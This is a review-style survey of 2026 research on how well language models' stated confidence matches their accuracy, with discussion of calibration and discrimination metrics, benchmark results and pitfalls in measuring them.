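In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models have information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence. They tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, asking each model every question 50 times to measure its success rate on that question. They then trained one probe to predict this success rate and another to predict stated confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space.

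In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's values had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across groups of questions, and the probe explained up to 55% of the variation between individual questions. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 perpendicular). This is limited evidence for a gap, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular too, and values along perpendicular directions can be correlated. The stronger evidence is that the probe predicted success much better than the model's own confidence did.

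Miao and Ungar used the probe to correct the stated confidence. For each question, they took the probe's estimate and asked the model for its confidence while pushing its activations by the amount that, on average, produced that number. On mathematics problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B. In effect, the model repeats the probe's estimate, so a developer could show users the estimate directly. The result still supports the claim that the information was available, at least for problems that differ widely in difficulty.

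They also report that asking for confidence and a solution together reverses the relation between the two directions, and suggest that reasoning interferes with judging confidence. But their combined prompt asked for the confidence first, and they measured the activations before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, the model reasoned before giving its confidence, and the reasoning improved discrimination.

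### Repair by training

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state more informative confidence. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence for that question, from 5% if none were correct to 95% if all were. Cacioli then trained the model to give its most frequent answer followed by the target confidence.

The registered plan used only the 1,107 questions where the most frequent answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This removed nearly all the low targets, so the model learned to state 95% even more consistently. After the plan failed, Cacioli repeated the training with all 2,000 questions:

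| Version | Accuracy | Share at top confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.2% | 97.7% | 0.554 |
| Trained on 1,107 questions | 49.6% | 98.4% | 0.509 |
| Trained on all 2,000 | 49.7% | 49.8% | 0.774 |

A control version, trained on all the questions but with the confidence targets shuffled, had an AUROC of 0.501. Practice with the format was therefore not enough, and the improvement came from pairing each question with its own target.

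The retrained model stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right on 22.3% of the answers given 5% and 77.1% of those given 95%, so it was underconfident by 17 points at 5% and overconfident by 18 at 95%. Its Brier score works out at about 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast at its base rate. Replacing the two values with 22% and 77% would lower the score to about 0.175. If the model had stated only 5% and 95%, it would have failed the first step of Cacioli's screen. It still beats the constant forecast, which the original model could not do by stating 95% almost every time.

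The training also lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, perhaps because the model practised giving wrong answers. Cacioli presents the second experiment as exploratory because it was not in the registered plan. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54% to 77%. But the model versions wrote their answers in different formats, and Cacioli extracted them with different programs, so part of the apparent gain in accuracy may come from the difference in extraction.

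The failed version resembles the reinforcement learning experiment by Wang, Luo and colleagues, in which AUROC did not rise, apparently because training could only reinforce confidence values the model already used. Supervised training can directly teach the model to state low values, but only if the training set includes questions the model gets wrong.

Gemma's improvement came mainly from separating easy questions from hard ones. Cacioli grouped the test questions by how many of ten sampled answers were correct and checked whether discrimination improved within each group. Confidence was constant in the easy group. AUROC rose by 0.18 in the hard group, though the interval included zero, and fell by 0.23 in the middle group. The retrained version might therefore go back to stating the same confidence for every question when a batch is of similar difficulty for the model.

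## Benchmark measurements of recent models

Developers have published few calibration figures, so most of what we know about recent models comes from outside researchers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine recent reports. They name the GPT-4 technical report as an earlier exception. It documented how training on human feedback affected calibration, but later releases did not continue the practice. Outside measurements now include models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. These measurements differ in their questions, prompts and scores, and a model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another.

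### Fifteen models on four kinds of question

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, published results for 15 models in July 2026. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 multiple-choice questions in four batches of 50:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
- calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer
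- recall of a particular word in a well-known book
- "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

One researcher wrote all the questions without using a language model, and the team keeps them private to prevent contamination. Each model answered the whole set three times, giving a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. The table shows the average results for some of the models. The last column is $a(1-a)$, the Brier score a model would get by always stating its accuracy $a$ as its confidence.

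| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant at own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
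| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score as their main measure of calibration and compare it with 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, which makes the random guesser a poor standard for calibration. If Claude Sonnet 4 had always stated exactly 57.8%, it would have been perfectly calibrated and would still have lost to the guesser.

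Comparing each model with its own constant gives a milder result. Of the five, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat their constants, Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matches its own, and only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite do worse. The two leaders have the same Brier score, but Claude Opus 4.6 improves on its constant by 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 28%, so more of the Gemini model's score comes from accuracy.

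The order at the top is uncertain. The reported standard deviations, such as 0.006 for Claude Opus 4.6, reflect only variation between repeated runs, not the choice of questions. If the squared errors varied as much as Model B's in the earlier example, the standard error from the choice of questions would be about 0.014, much larger than the 0.002 gap between the leaders and the human tester.

That tester was one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. We can't infer from one person's result how people in general would do. The published figures are also inconsistent, because the tester's accuracies on the four batches (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%, not 70.5%.

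On a mixed set of questions, a forecaster can improve its score just by recognising the type of question. With those four accuracies, always stating 66% would give a Brier score of 0.224. Stating the right accuracy for each batch would lower it to 0.157, even if the forecaster could not tell right answers from wrong ones within a batch. A good overall score on ConfidenceBench is therefore weak evidence about a user's batch of similar questions. The results by question type are more relevant.

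Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, used the full range of confidence, and its share of right answers rose steadily with its stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst, stated confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100% in nearly all its replies. Two clusters can be informative, as Model B's were, but too many of Flash-Lite's confident answers were wrong, and its accuracy barely changed with its stated confidence.

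GPT-5 allows a cleaner comparison because ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran it at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. Increasing effort from low to standard may have helped, but there is no sign of a further gain at high effort. ECE differed little across the three levels, at 0.078, 0.067 and 0.076 respectively.

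### When the model can only guess

On the unknowable questions, many models stated 25% confidence but were right considerably more often. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence. The label fits in the plain sense that stated confidence was below accuracy, but it is less clear what the models failed to recognise.

The options may have contained clues. Someone who writes three wrong answers to go with a true one may make the true one more specific, or put it in some positions more often than others. General knowledge can also help. A model trained on text about Madrid may have learned which colours are common for kiosks there, even if it has no information about this kiosk. That is some evidence, so its stated confidence should be above 25%. A clue in the wording would also justify higher confidence on this batch, but not on other unknowable questions whose options contain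 no such clue.

The human tester got 14 of the 50 right, or 28%. The Wilson interval runs from 17% to 42%, so the questions may contain no clues or fairly strong ones. Chance could also explain a single model's result, since a guesser would get 19 or more of the 50 right about 3% of the time. A better check would be to show models the four options without the question. If they still picked the right one more than a quarter of the time, the options themselves would contain clues.

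The prompt probably also affected the number, because it told the models that 25 means "you are guessing randomly among the 4 options". A model that classified a question as a guess only had to copy that number. The batch is good evidence that many models recognise questions they have no way of answering, but weak evidence that they can estimate a low probability themselves.

### Items with known probabilities

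In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study published in May 2026, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues had models work out the probability without such a hint. A question in their LifeEval set gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

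The researchers didn't need to find out when anyone died. They calculated the probability that each guess would succeed from a life table, which lists the chance of dying at each age. If the model guesses age $k$ with a radius of $r$ years, the probability is

$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that a person of that sex who has reached the given age will live to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at age $i$ after reaching it. For a guess of 78 with a radius of 5, the sum runs from 73 to 83.

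This removes a large source of noise, because the tester can compare a stated 35% directly with $p$ instead of with a mark of right or wrong. Michael and colleagues had preregistered scoring each guess as inside or outside the true range, but later switched to probabilities. The table gives death rates for 2022 only, so answers that assume people will live longer in future would be marked slightly wrong, but this could not account for the largest errors.

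With a radius of one year, the 11 models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a radius of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Stated confidence rose with the radius, but by less than the true probability did. The models were overconfident by 25 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by 12 on the easiest.

In studies of human judgement, this pattern is called the hard-easy effect. LifeEval gives unusually clear evidence of it because the radius changes the difficulty while the topic and wording stay the same. Near-constant confidence would produce the same pattern. Michael and colleagues measured the slope at which overconfidence grew with difficulty. For a model that makes good guesses, a slope of 1 means that its confidence doesn't respond to difficulty.

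| | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged about 80% whatever the difficulty. The reasoning models' stated confidence followed the true probabilities closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. The reasoning models also rounded less, with 61% of their confidences being multiples of five, compared with 91% for the chat models.

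Reasoning may not be the only cause of the reasoning models' better calibration. The chat models also did some reasoning, since all the models wrote a short explanation before answering, and the reasoning models were mostly newer or larger. Some may also have memorized the life table. A language model that checked their explanations found strong signs of this in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from OpenAI's o3. But it found almost none for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which still had lower ECEs (0.040 and 0.063) than any chat model.

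LifeEval tests whether a model can judge difficulty that is apparent from the question. For example, a guess is more likely to be right if it only has to be within 20 years rather than within one. A question about an obscure bridge's date doesn't show whether the model remembers that date correctly, so a model could do well on LifeEval and still state the same confidence in its answer for every bridge.

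The results also seem to conflict with those for the unknowable questions, where models were too cautious about very difficult items. The difference in prompts is a likely reason. ConfidenceBench gave models a number for guessing, while LifeEval left them to work out that their chance of success was around 10%.

The same researchers again found both overconfidence and underconfidence on five ordinary question sets. GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on 86 logic questions from a law-school entrance exam but answered only 36% correctly. The reasoning model o3 stated 76% confidence on 173 reading questions from a college entrance exam and answered 98% correctly.

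### The same confidence on easy and hard tasks

GPT-5.6 Sol's mean stated confidence was nearly the same on two tasks, although its accuracy differed by 14 points. Sánchez (2026) reports the results in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a September 2026 audit by the company Toryx. On a quiz about reading charts, the model's mean confidence was 97.9% and its accuracy was 97.1%. On questions that required combining facts from several financial documents, its mean confidence was 98.5% but its accuracy was 82.9%. The model seemed almost perfectly calibrated on the first task and overconfident by about 16 points on the second.

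All 123 of its answers about the documents had a confidence of 90% or more. Claude Fable 5 answered the same questions with more variation:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 1 | 100% |
| 60–79% | 5 | 80% |
| 80–89% | 20 | 65% |
| 90–100% | 97 | 95% |

Treating each confidence band as one level gives an AUROC of about 0.72. A user who checked the 26 answers with stated confidence below 90% would find 8 of the 13 errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the bands don't help a user decide which answers to check first, although differences within the 90% to 100% range might.

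The 123 answers came from only 41 questions, which each model answered three times. Even if we count only 41 independent items, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy runs from 69% to 91%, well below its stated confidence of 98.5%. Grading errors are a greater concern than the small sample. Sánchez found that the grader rejected correct answers written in unexpected forms, such as a date in a different format. A version that accepted more forms changed 46 marks from wrong to right among nearly 1,500 answers from six models. This raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, too little to remove a gap of 16 points, but a fuller human review suggested that some other conclusions depended on the grader. For example, when the models had to search through irrelevant documents, 72% of the answers that the original grader marked wrong had a confidence of at least 80%. Under the review's provisional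 revised marks, the share was about 50%.

The related model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was much less well calibrated on open research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked it in August 2026 to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model gave each conjecture a probability, then tried to prove or disprove it. An audit removed 13 unsuitable problems. On the other 87, the model's mean forecast was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, whereas always stating 10% would have given a Brier score of 0.093.

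The design guaranteed part of this result. The model could include only problems it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, so with nine successes its overconfidence had to be at least 40 points. Selecting problems with high forecasts also selects many forecasts that are too high. The experiment shows that the model was very poor at finding problems it could solve, but not that it would be overconfident by 51 points on problems somebody else chose.

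The model's AUROC was 0.714, which Khaitan and colleagues take as a sign that its forecasts are useful for ranking problems. With only nine successes, the AUROC of uninformative forecasts would have a standard error of 0.10, so the result is about two standard errors above chance. One argument solved two linked problems and another solved three, so perhaps only six of the successes were independent. The evidence that the model could rank these problems is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it was overconfident.

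### Confidence before and after solving

The model made its forecasts about conjectures before trying to solve them. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, October 2026) measured the effect of this timing. The model first saw only the question and was asked to estimate its chance of solving it, without starting to solve it. A second prompt requested a solution with reasoning. In a third, the model saw the question and its own answer, and was asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

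The model gives the first number before it answers, so that number can reflect only how hard the question looks and how well the model expects to do on such questions. If every question in a batch were equally hard for the model, the first number should be the same every time. The second number can also reflect what happened during the attempt, such as a step that didn't work.

Kale tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics questions from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles:

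| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

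Discrimination changed most for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics. Its confidence before solving did not separate the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its confidence afterwards separated them well. The 95% intervals for AUROC are wide, from 0.41 to 0.59 before solving and from 0.71 to 0.88 after, but they don't overlap. In the other five rows, the before and after intervals overlap.

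Kale's 450-token limit on replies, which is short for a mathematical argument, complicates the explanation. If the limit cut off a solution, the model could later give it low confidence just because it was unfinished. The answer would probably also be marked wrong, which would raise AUROC without showing that the model could find mistakes in finished solutions. The size of this effect depends on how many answers reached the limit, and repeating the experiment with room for complete solutions would measure it.

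On logic puzzles, attempting an answer before stating confidence lowered GPT-5.4's ECE by 0.20 but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.13, and in both cases the intervals are clearly separate. Asking for confidence after the answer is therefore not always better, even for the same questions and prompts. Kale suggests that writing out a solution can create false certainty.

Kale also translated the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, which changed ECE by at most 0.05. ECE rose more on new Marathi questions about local news. For confidence stated after answering, it was 0.287 for GPT-5.4 and 0.255 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.194 and 0.077 on English trivia. Language was probably not the main cause, since translation alone had little effect. The local questions also differed from the trivia in other ways, so their local subject matter may not be the only cause.

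### Differences between subjects

Most of these studies cover a few models or a few hundred questions. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, collected answers and confidences from 33 models in March and April 2026, using 1,500 MMLU questions divided equally among six groups of subjects. The average AUROCs were:

| Subjects | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
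| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

Applied subjects, such as law and accounting, ranked first in all 500 random resamplings of the questions. After correction for multiple comparisons, their lead over factual recall was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences among the other five groups. Difficulty doesn't easily explain the ranking, because the models were least accurate on the applied questions. Cacioli suggests that a model may detect gaps in its professional knowledge more easily than errors in its reasoning, but did not test this.

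The averages don't show how one model does in one subject. The median combination of model and subject group had only 20 wrong answers, and 28 of the 198 combinations had fewer than ten. When Cacioli split the questions randomly into halves, a model's pattern across the six groups in one half had a median correlation of 0.16 with its pattern in the other. Overall AUROC was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves across the models. It ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

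In the first version of the dataset, the software mistakenly entered a confidence of 50 when it could not find one in a reply. This happened for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 replies, and Cacioli at first reported that the model's confidence was almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.530. After the correction, AUROC was 0.800 on the 518 usable replies. Those replies are not a random sample, so the second figure is also uncertain, but the software error caused the near-chance result. An unexpectedly common confidence value is a reason to check a few original replies before attributing it to the model.

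AUROC can rise from one model to the next even if the newer model is no better at doubting its errors. Cacioli looked at questions that an older model had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of Gemma 3 27B's 321 confident errors, but was almost as confident as Gemma 3 on those it still got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Claude Opus 4.1's 80 confident errors, but its confidence on the remaining errors was an average of 8 points lower. When Gemma 4 made mistakes that Gemma 3 had not, its mean confidence was 91%, so a user would have had little warning.

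### One model on several benchmarks

Several of these researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, so their benchmarks can be compared. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) also includes this model. The paper proposes other ways of estimating confidence and gives results for ordinary verbalised confidence in three comparisons.

| Questions and date | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ConfidenceBench, July 2026 | 0.096 | – |
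| MMLU, March–April 2026 | – | 0.777 |
| Trivia, October 2026 | 0.077 | 0.703 |
| Mathematics, October 2026 | 0.108 | 0.791 |
| Logic puzzles, October 2026 | 0.472 | 0.695 |
| First comparison, September 2026 | 0.025 | 0.851 |
| Second comparison, September 2026 | 0.059 | 0.696 |
| Third comparison, September 2026 | 0.075 | 0.670 |

AUROC was always well above chance, between 0.67 and 0.85. ECE varied almost twentyfold, mainly because of the logic puzzles. The ECE of 0.472 on those puzzles means that the model, if it was overconfident throughout, got at most 53% of them right. A model must lower its confidence a lot to stay calibrated on such questions, and none of the models in these studies lowered it enough on all the hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 on ConfidenceBench, but on *Humanity's Last Exam*, where it got fewer than half the questions right, Zhai and colleagues measured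 a calibration error of 32 points even after repairing the answer key.

Some other apparent conflicts come from the choice of score. On ConfidenceBench, most models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics, while on MMLU, formal reasoning had the lowest AUROC. These results are compatible because AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and a model can be well calibrated without separating them well.

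The choice of score can also change which model looks better. In the third comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had less than half the ECE of Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.075 against 0.159), but Gemini had the higher AUROC (0.748 against 0.670). Claude's confidence would be more useful to someone acting on the stated percentages, and Gemini's to someone who only wants to know which answers to check first.

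The first comparison also suggests that stated confidence has become more competitive with other signals. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.749 for agreement among ten sampled answers. Agreement was more informative in the small Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues studied, and slightly more informative for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an AUROC of 0.810 compared with 0.785 for stated confidence.

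## What happens when the mix of questions changes

A model's calibration depends on the set of questions, so a result from one set may not hold for another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025 on one set and 0.472 on another. Changing the mix of questions can change the calibration even if the model's answer and stated confidence on each question stay the same.

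### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose a batch has 20 questions about road bridges and 20 about railway bridges, and the model states 80% confidence on all of them. It answers 19 of the road questions and 13 of the railway questions correctly, for a total of 32 out of 40, or 80%. The calibration gap is zero. The ECE is also zero, whatever bins the tester uses, because every item has the same confidence. But the model is underconfident by 15 points on road bridges and overconfident by 15 points on railway bridges.

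If 95% and 65% are also its long-run accuracies on the two kinds, and a share $s$ of the questions concern road bridges, then

$$\text{gap} = 0.80-\left[0.95s+0.65(1-s)\right]=0.15-0.30s$$

| Share of road bridges | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | −15 points |
| 75% | 87.5% | −7.5 points |
| 50% | 80% | 0 |
| 25% | 72.5% | +7.5 points |
| 0% | 65% | +15 points |

The model behaves the same way in every row. It looks calibrated in the middle row only because the tester happened to include equal numbers of each kind of question.

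A stricter standard is calibration within groups. For every group $g$ and every confidence $c$ that the model states in it,

$$P(\text{right}\mid \text{confidence}=c,\ \text{group}=g)=c$$

A model that always states the same confidence can meet this standard only if it is equally accurate in every group. The bridge model would have to state 95% confidence for road bridges and 65% for railway bridges. It would then be calibrated on any mixture of the two, as long as its accuracy on each kind stayed the same.

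The drawback is that each group needs its own sample. The Wilson intervals for the example run from 76% to 99% for road bridges and from 43% to 82% for railway bridges. Both intervals include the stated confidence of 80%, so neither half of the batch is enough to reject it. By the earlier power calculation, a tester would need about 62 railway bridges to have an 80% chance of detecting overconfidence of 15 points, and about 137 to detect 10 points. If the model states several confidence levels, each level needs roughly that many items in each group.

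Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a tester checks ten groups at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated model will fail at least one test about 40% of the time. It is therefore better to choose a few groups before marking the answers.

### Groups that depend on the marks

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use an extreme case to show that calibration depends on the question set. They take a model that is perfectly calibrated on a whole set and keep only the questions it got wrong. Its accuracy on these is zero at every confidence level, so it is overconfident whenever it states more than 0%.

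The arithmetic is correct, but this group is not a fair test of a model. Even a forecaster who knew every true probability would fail it. If they correctly gave 80% to each of many independent events, they would be overconfident by 80 points on the events that didn't happen. A fair group is one a tester can pick out without knowing which questions the model got right, such as questions that share a topic, template or source. Matta and colleagues also mention dividing questions by topic, and the two kinds of bridge show that their argument holds for groups chosen that way.

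Selecting questions by difficulty is a less clear case. A tester can choose questions that other models missed without looking at the tested model's results, but this selection uses information that the tested model didn't have. A model with good judgement may therefore be somewhat overconfident on these questions.

### Tests of coherence

Matta and colleagues propose supplementing calibration with tests of coherence, which examine whether a model's confidences could all belong to one consistent set of probabilities. These tests rely on logical relations between answers, so the results don't depend on how many questions the model gets right. Some of them use two-step questions, such as "In which country was the designer of the Quellby bridge born?" The requirements are:

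- Normalisation: the confidences in all the different answers to a question add up to 1.
- Conjunction: confidence in the answer to a two-step question equals confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second step, given the correct answer to the first.
- Entailment: confidence in a two-step question is no higher than confidence in its second step, given the correct answer to the first.
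- Paraphrase: confidence stays the same when the tester rewords the question.

A model that states the same confidence $c$ for every answer always passes the entailment and paraphrase tests. Its error on the conjunction test is $c-c^2$, which is 0.19 at 75% confidence but only 0.01 at 99%. Constant confidence near 100% therefore passes three of the four tests, even though it contains no information. It fails the normalisation test because five different answers at 99% each add up to 495%.

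Matta and colleagues found this pattern in a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each question and compared verbalised confidence with agreement among the samples:

| Measure | Verbalised confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, mean distance from 1 | 5.06 | 0 |
| Conjunction, mean error | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Entailment, share of questions violating it | 4.9% | 31.0% |
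| Paraphrase, mean difference | 0.025 | 0.163 |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.83 |

Agreement satisfies normalisation by definition, since the shares of the 16 samples add up to 1. Agreement did much worse than verbalised confidence on the other three coherence tests, but it was far better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Verbalised confidence did well on those three tests because it was almost always close to 100%.

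Matta and colleagues present coherence tests as a way to expose confidence that only looks calibrated. This model's verbalised confidence didn't look calibrated, since its calibration error, a version of ECE that squares the distances, was 0.78. Llama 3.2 3B, one of their smaller models, is a better example. Its verbalised confidence had a calibration error of 0.000, but its confidences missed the required total by exactly 1. A model that stated 0% for every answer and got every answer wrong would have the same scores.

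The entailment result for agreement is also open to doubt, because a coherent model can violate the requirement. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a particular engineer designed the bridge, and certain that he was born in France. If the tester reveals that the designer was someone the model knows nothing about, the model should become less confident about the designer's country of birth. Part of the 31% may be reasonable changes of this kind. Another part is probably noise, since a share near 50% has a standard error of 12.5 points with 16 samples. Matta and colleagues argue against noise by showing that the differences between paraphrases grew with more samples, but that evidence concerns a different test.

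### Difficulty that anyone could recognise

If the bridge model stated 95% for road bridges and 65% for railway bridges, its AUROC would be 0.73 on the 40 items but still 0.5 within each kind of bridge. All its discrimination would come from knowing that railway bridges are harder, which another model might also know. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimator that used only the difficulty of each question reached an AUROC of 0.83.

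Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether real models' self-assessments contain more information about the model than this. They gave 20 models between 421 and 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They asked for a yes or no, rather than a percentage, to questions such as whether the model could answer without seeing a relevant passage.

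Moran and Whiting first looked for a common pattern in the replies. Their analysis assumes that each model places questions on a continuous scale of difficulty and answers yes when the difficulty is below its own cut-off. They used the agreement between each pair of models to estimate how strongly the underlying judgements were correlated, then looked for factors that many models shared. On SQuAD, which they turned into a set of general-knowledge questions by removing the reading passages, a single factor explained about 55% of the variation. The models seemed to rank the questions by difficulty similarly but differ in how readily they answered yes. This statistical model did not fit the mathematics and programming benchmarks well, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

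Moran and Whiting then compared models in pairs. If a model's stated confidence reflects its particular strengths, then when one model predicts that it can answer a question and the other predicts that it can't, the first should be more likely to succeed. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation. It averaged 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Differences in overall accuracy can produce small positive values, because a strong model that always predicts success will usually do better than a weak one that always predicts failure. When they compared only models of similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on five of the six benchmarks.

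The exception was MATH, a set of competition problems, where the relation came almost entirely from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. Many reasoning models had solved the problem before stating whether they could.

Moran and Whiting also checked whether the questions that models predicted they would get right were the ones they got right. The correlation between the shared confidence factor and a similar factor for performance was 0.59 on SQuAD. It fell to 0.23 when they kept only questions on which the models differed, with between 10% and 90% predicting success and between 10% and 90% succeeding. The same restriction lowered the correlation on Omni-MATH from 0.43 to 0.08.

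The researchers chose one or two typical models for each benchmark and asked each one 20 times whether it could answer a given question. In six of seven cases, the average reply of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own 20 replies did. On legal questions, a simple classifier trained on the wording of the question predicted the success of a Gemini Flash model with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.47 for the model's own replies. The classifier may simply have recognised which task a question came from, since the legal benchmark combines many tasks.

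Despite these results, verbalised confidence may still contain knowledge specific to the model. A yes or no answer doesn't distinguish 55% confidence from 95%, and two models that both say yes count as tied. The models also mostly replied before attempting the question, and in Kale's experiment Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics was informative only after the attempt. Moran and Whiting exclude solving the problem first because they want to measure self-knowledge without an attempt, but a user who wants to know whether an answer is right has no reason to exclude it.

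Two of the statistical comparisons are also biased toward the study's conclusion. Removing questions on which nearly all models agree narrows the range of both factors, which usually lowers their correlation even if the relation between them hasn't changed. An average over many models has less random variation than one model's replies, so it could predict better without containing different information. In the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, each of two models was also somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other model's. The "no signs" in the study's title is therefore too strong as a general claim, but the study makes it likely that much of the discrimination on mixed benchmarks comes from difficulty that many models can recognise.

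A batch of similar questions tests discrimination more strictly than a mixed batch, because a high AUROC there requires the model's confidence to reflect something about the particular answer, such as how well the model remembers one bridge's date.

Similar questions still differ in obvious ways; some bridges, for example, are more famous than others. To find out how much this matters, the tester can ask a second model the same questions and use that model's confidence to predict which of the first model's answers are correct. If this works as well as using the first model's own confidence, there is no evidence that the first model's confidence reflects anything specific to its own answers. As with any comparison of AUROCs, 40 questions are too few for a precise result.

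### Comparing models with different accuracy

Differences in difficulty affect comparisons between models too, because the same questions are easier for a more accurate model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show how this can make one model look better calibrated than another. They consider two models that have the same distribution of confidence on their right answers, with mean $\mu_1$, and the same distribution on their wrong answers, with mean $\mu_0$. The models differ only in their accuracy $a$. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. The mean confidence is $\mu_0+a(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, so

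$$\text{ECE}=\mu_0-a\left[1-(\mu_1-\mu_0)\right]$$

ECE falls as accuracy rises. Suppose two models each state 90% confidence on average when they are right and 80% when they are wrong. The ECE is 0.26 at 60% accuracy and 0.08 at 80% accuracy. The Brier score also changes linearly with accuracy $a$, because it is the average squared error on right answers times $a$ plus the average squared error on wrong answers times $1-a$.

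Yang and colleagues propose three comparisons that control for accuracy:

- Keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- Reweight the more accurate model's answers so that its weighted accuracy equals the other model's.
- Have both models rate the same pool of answers, which contains one answer from each.

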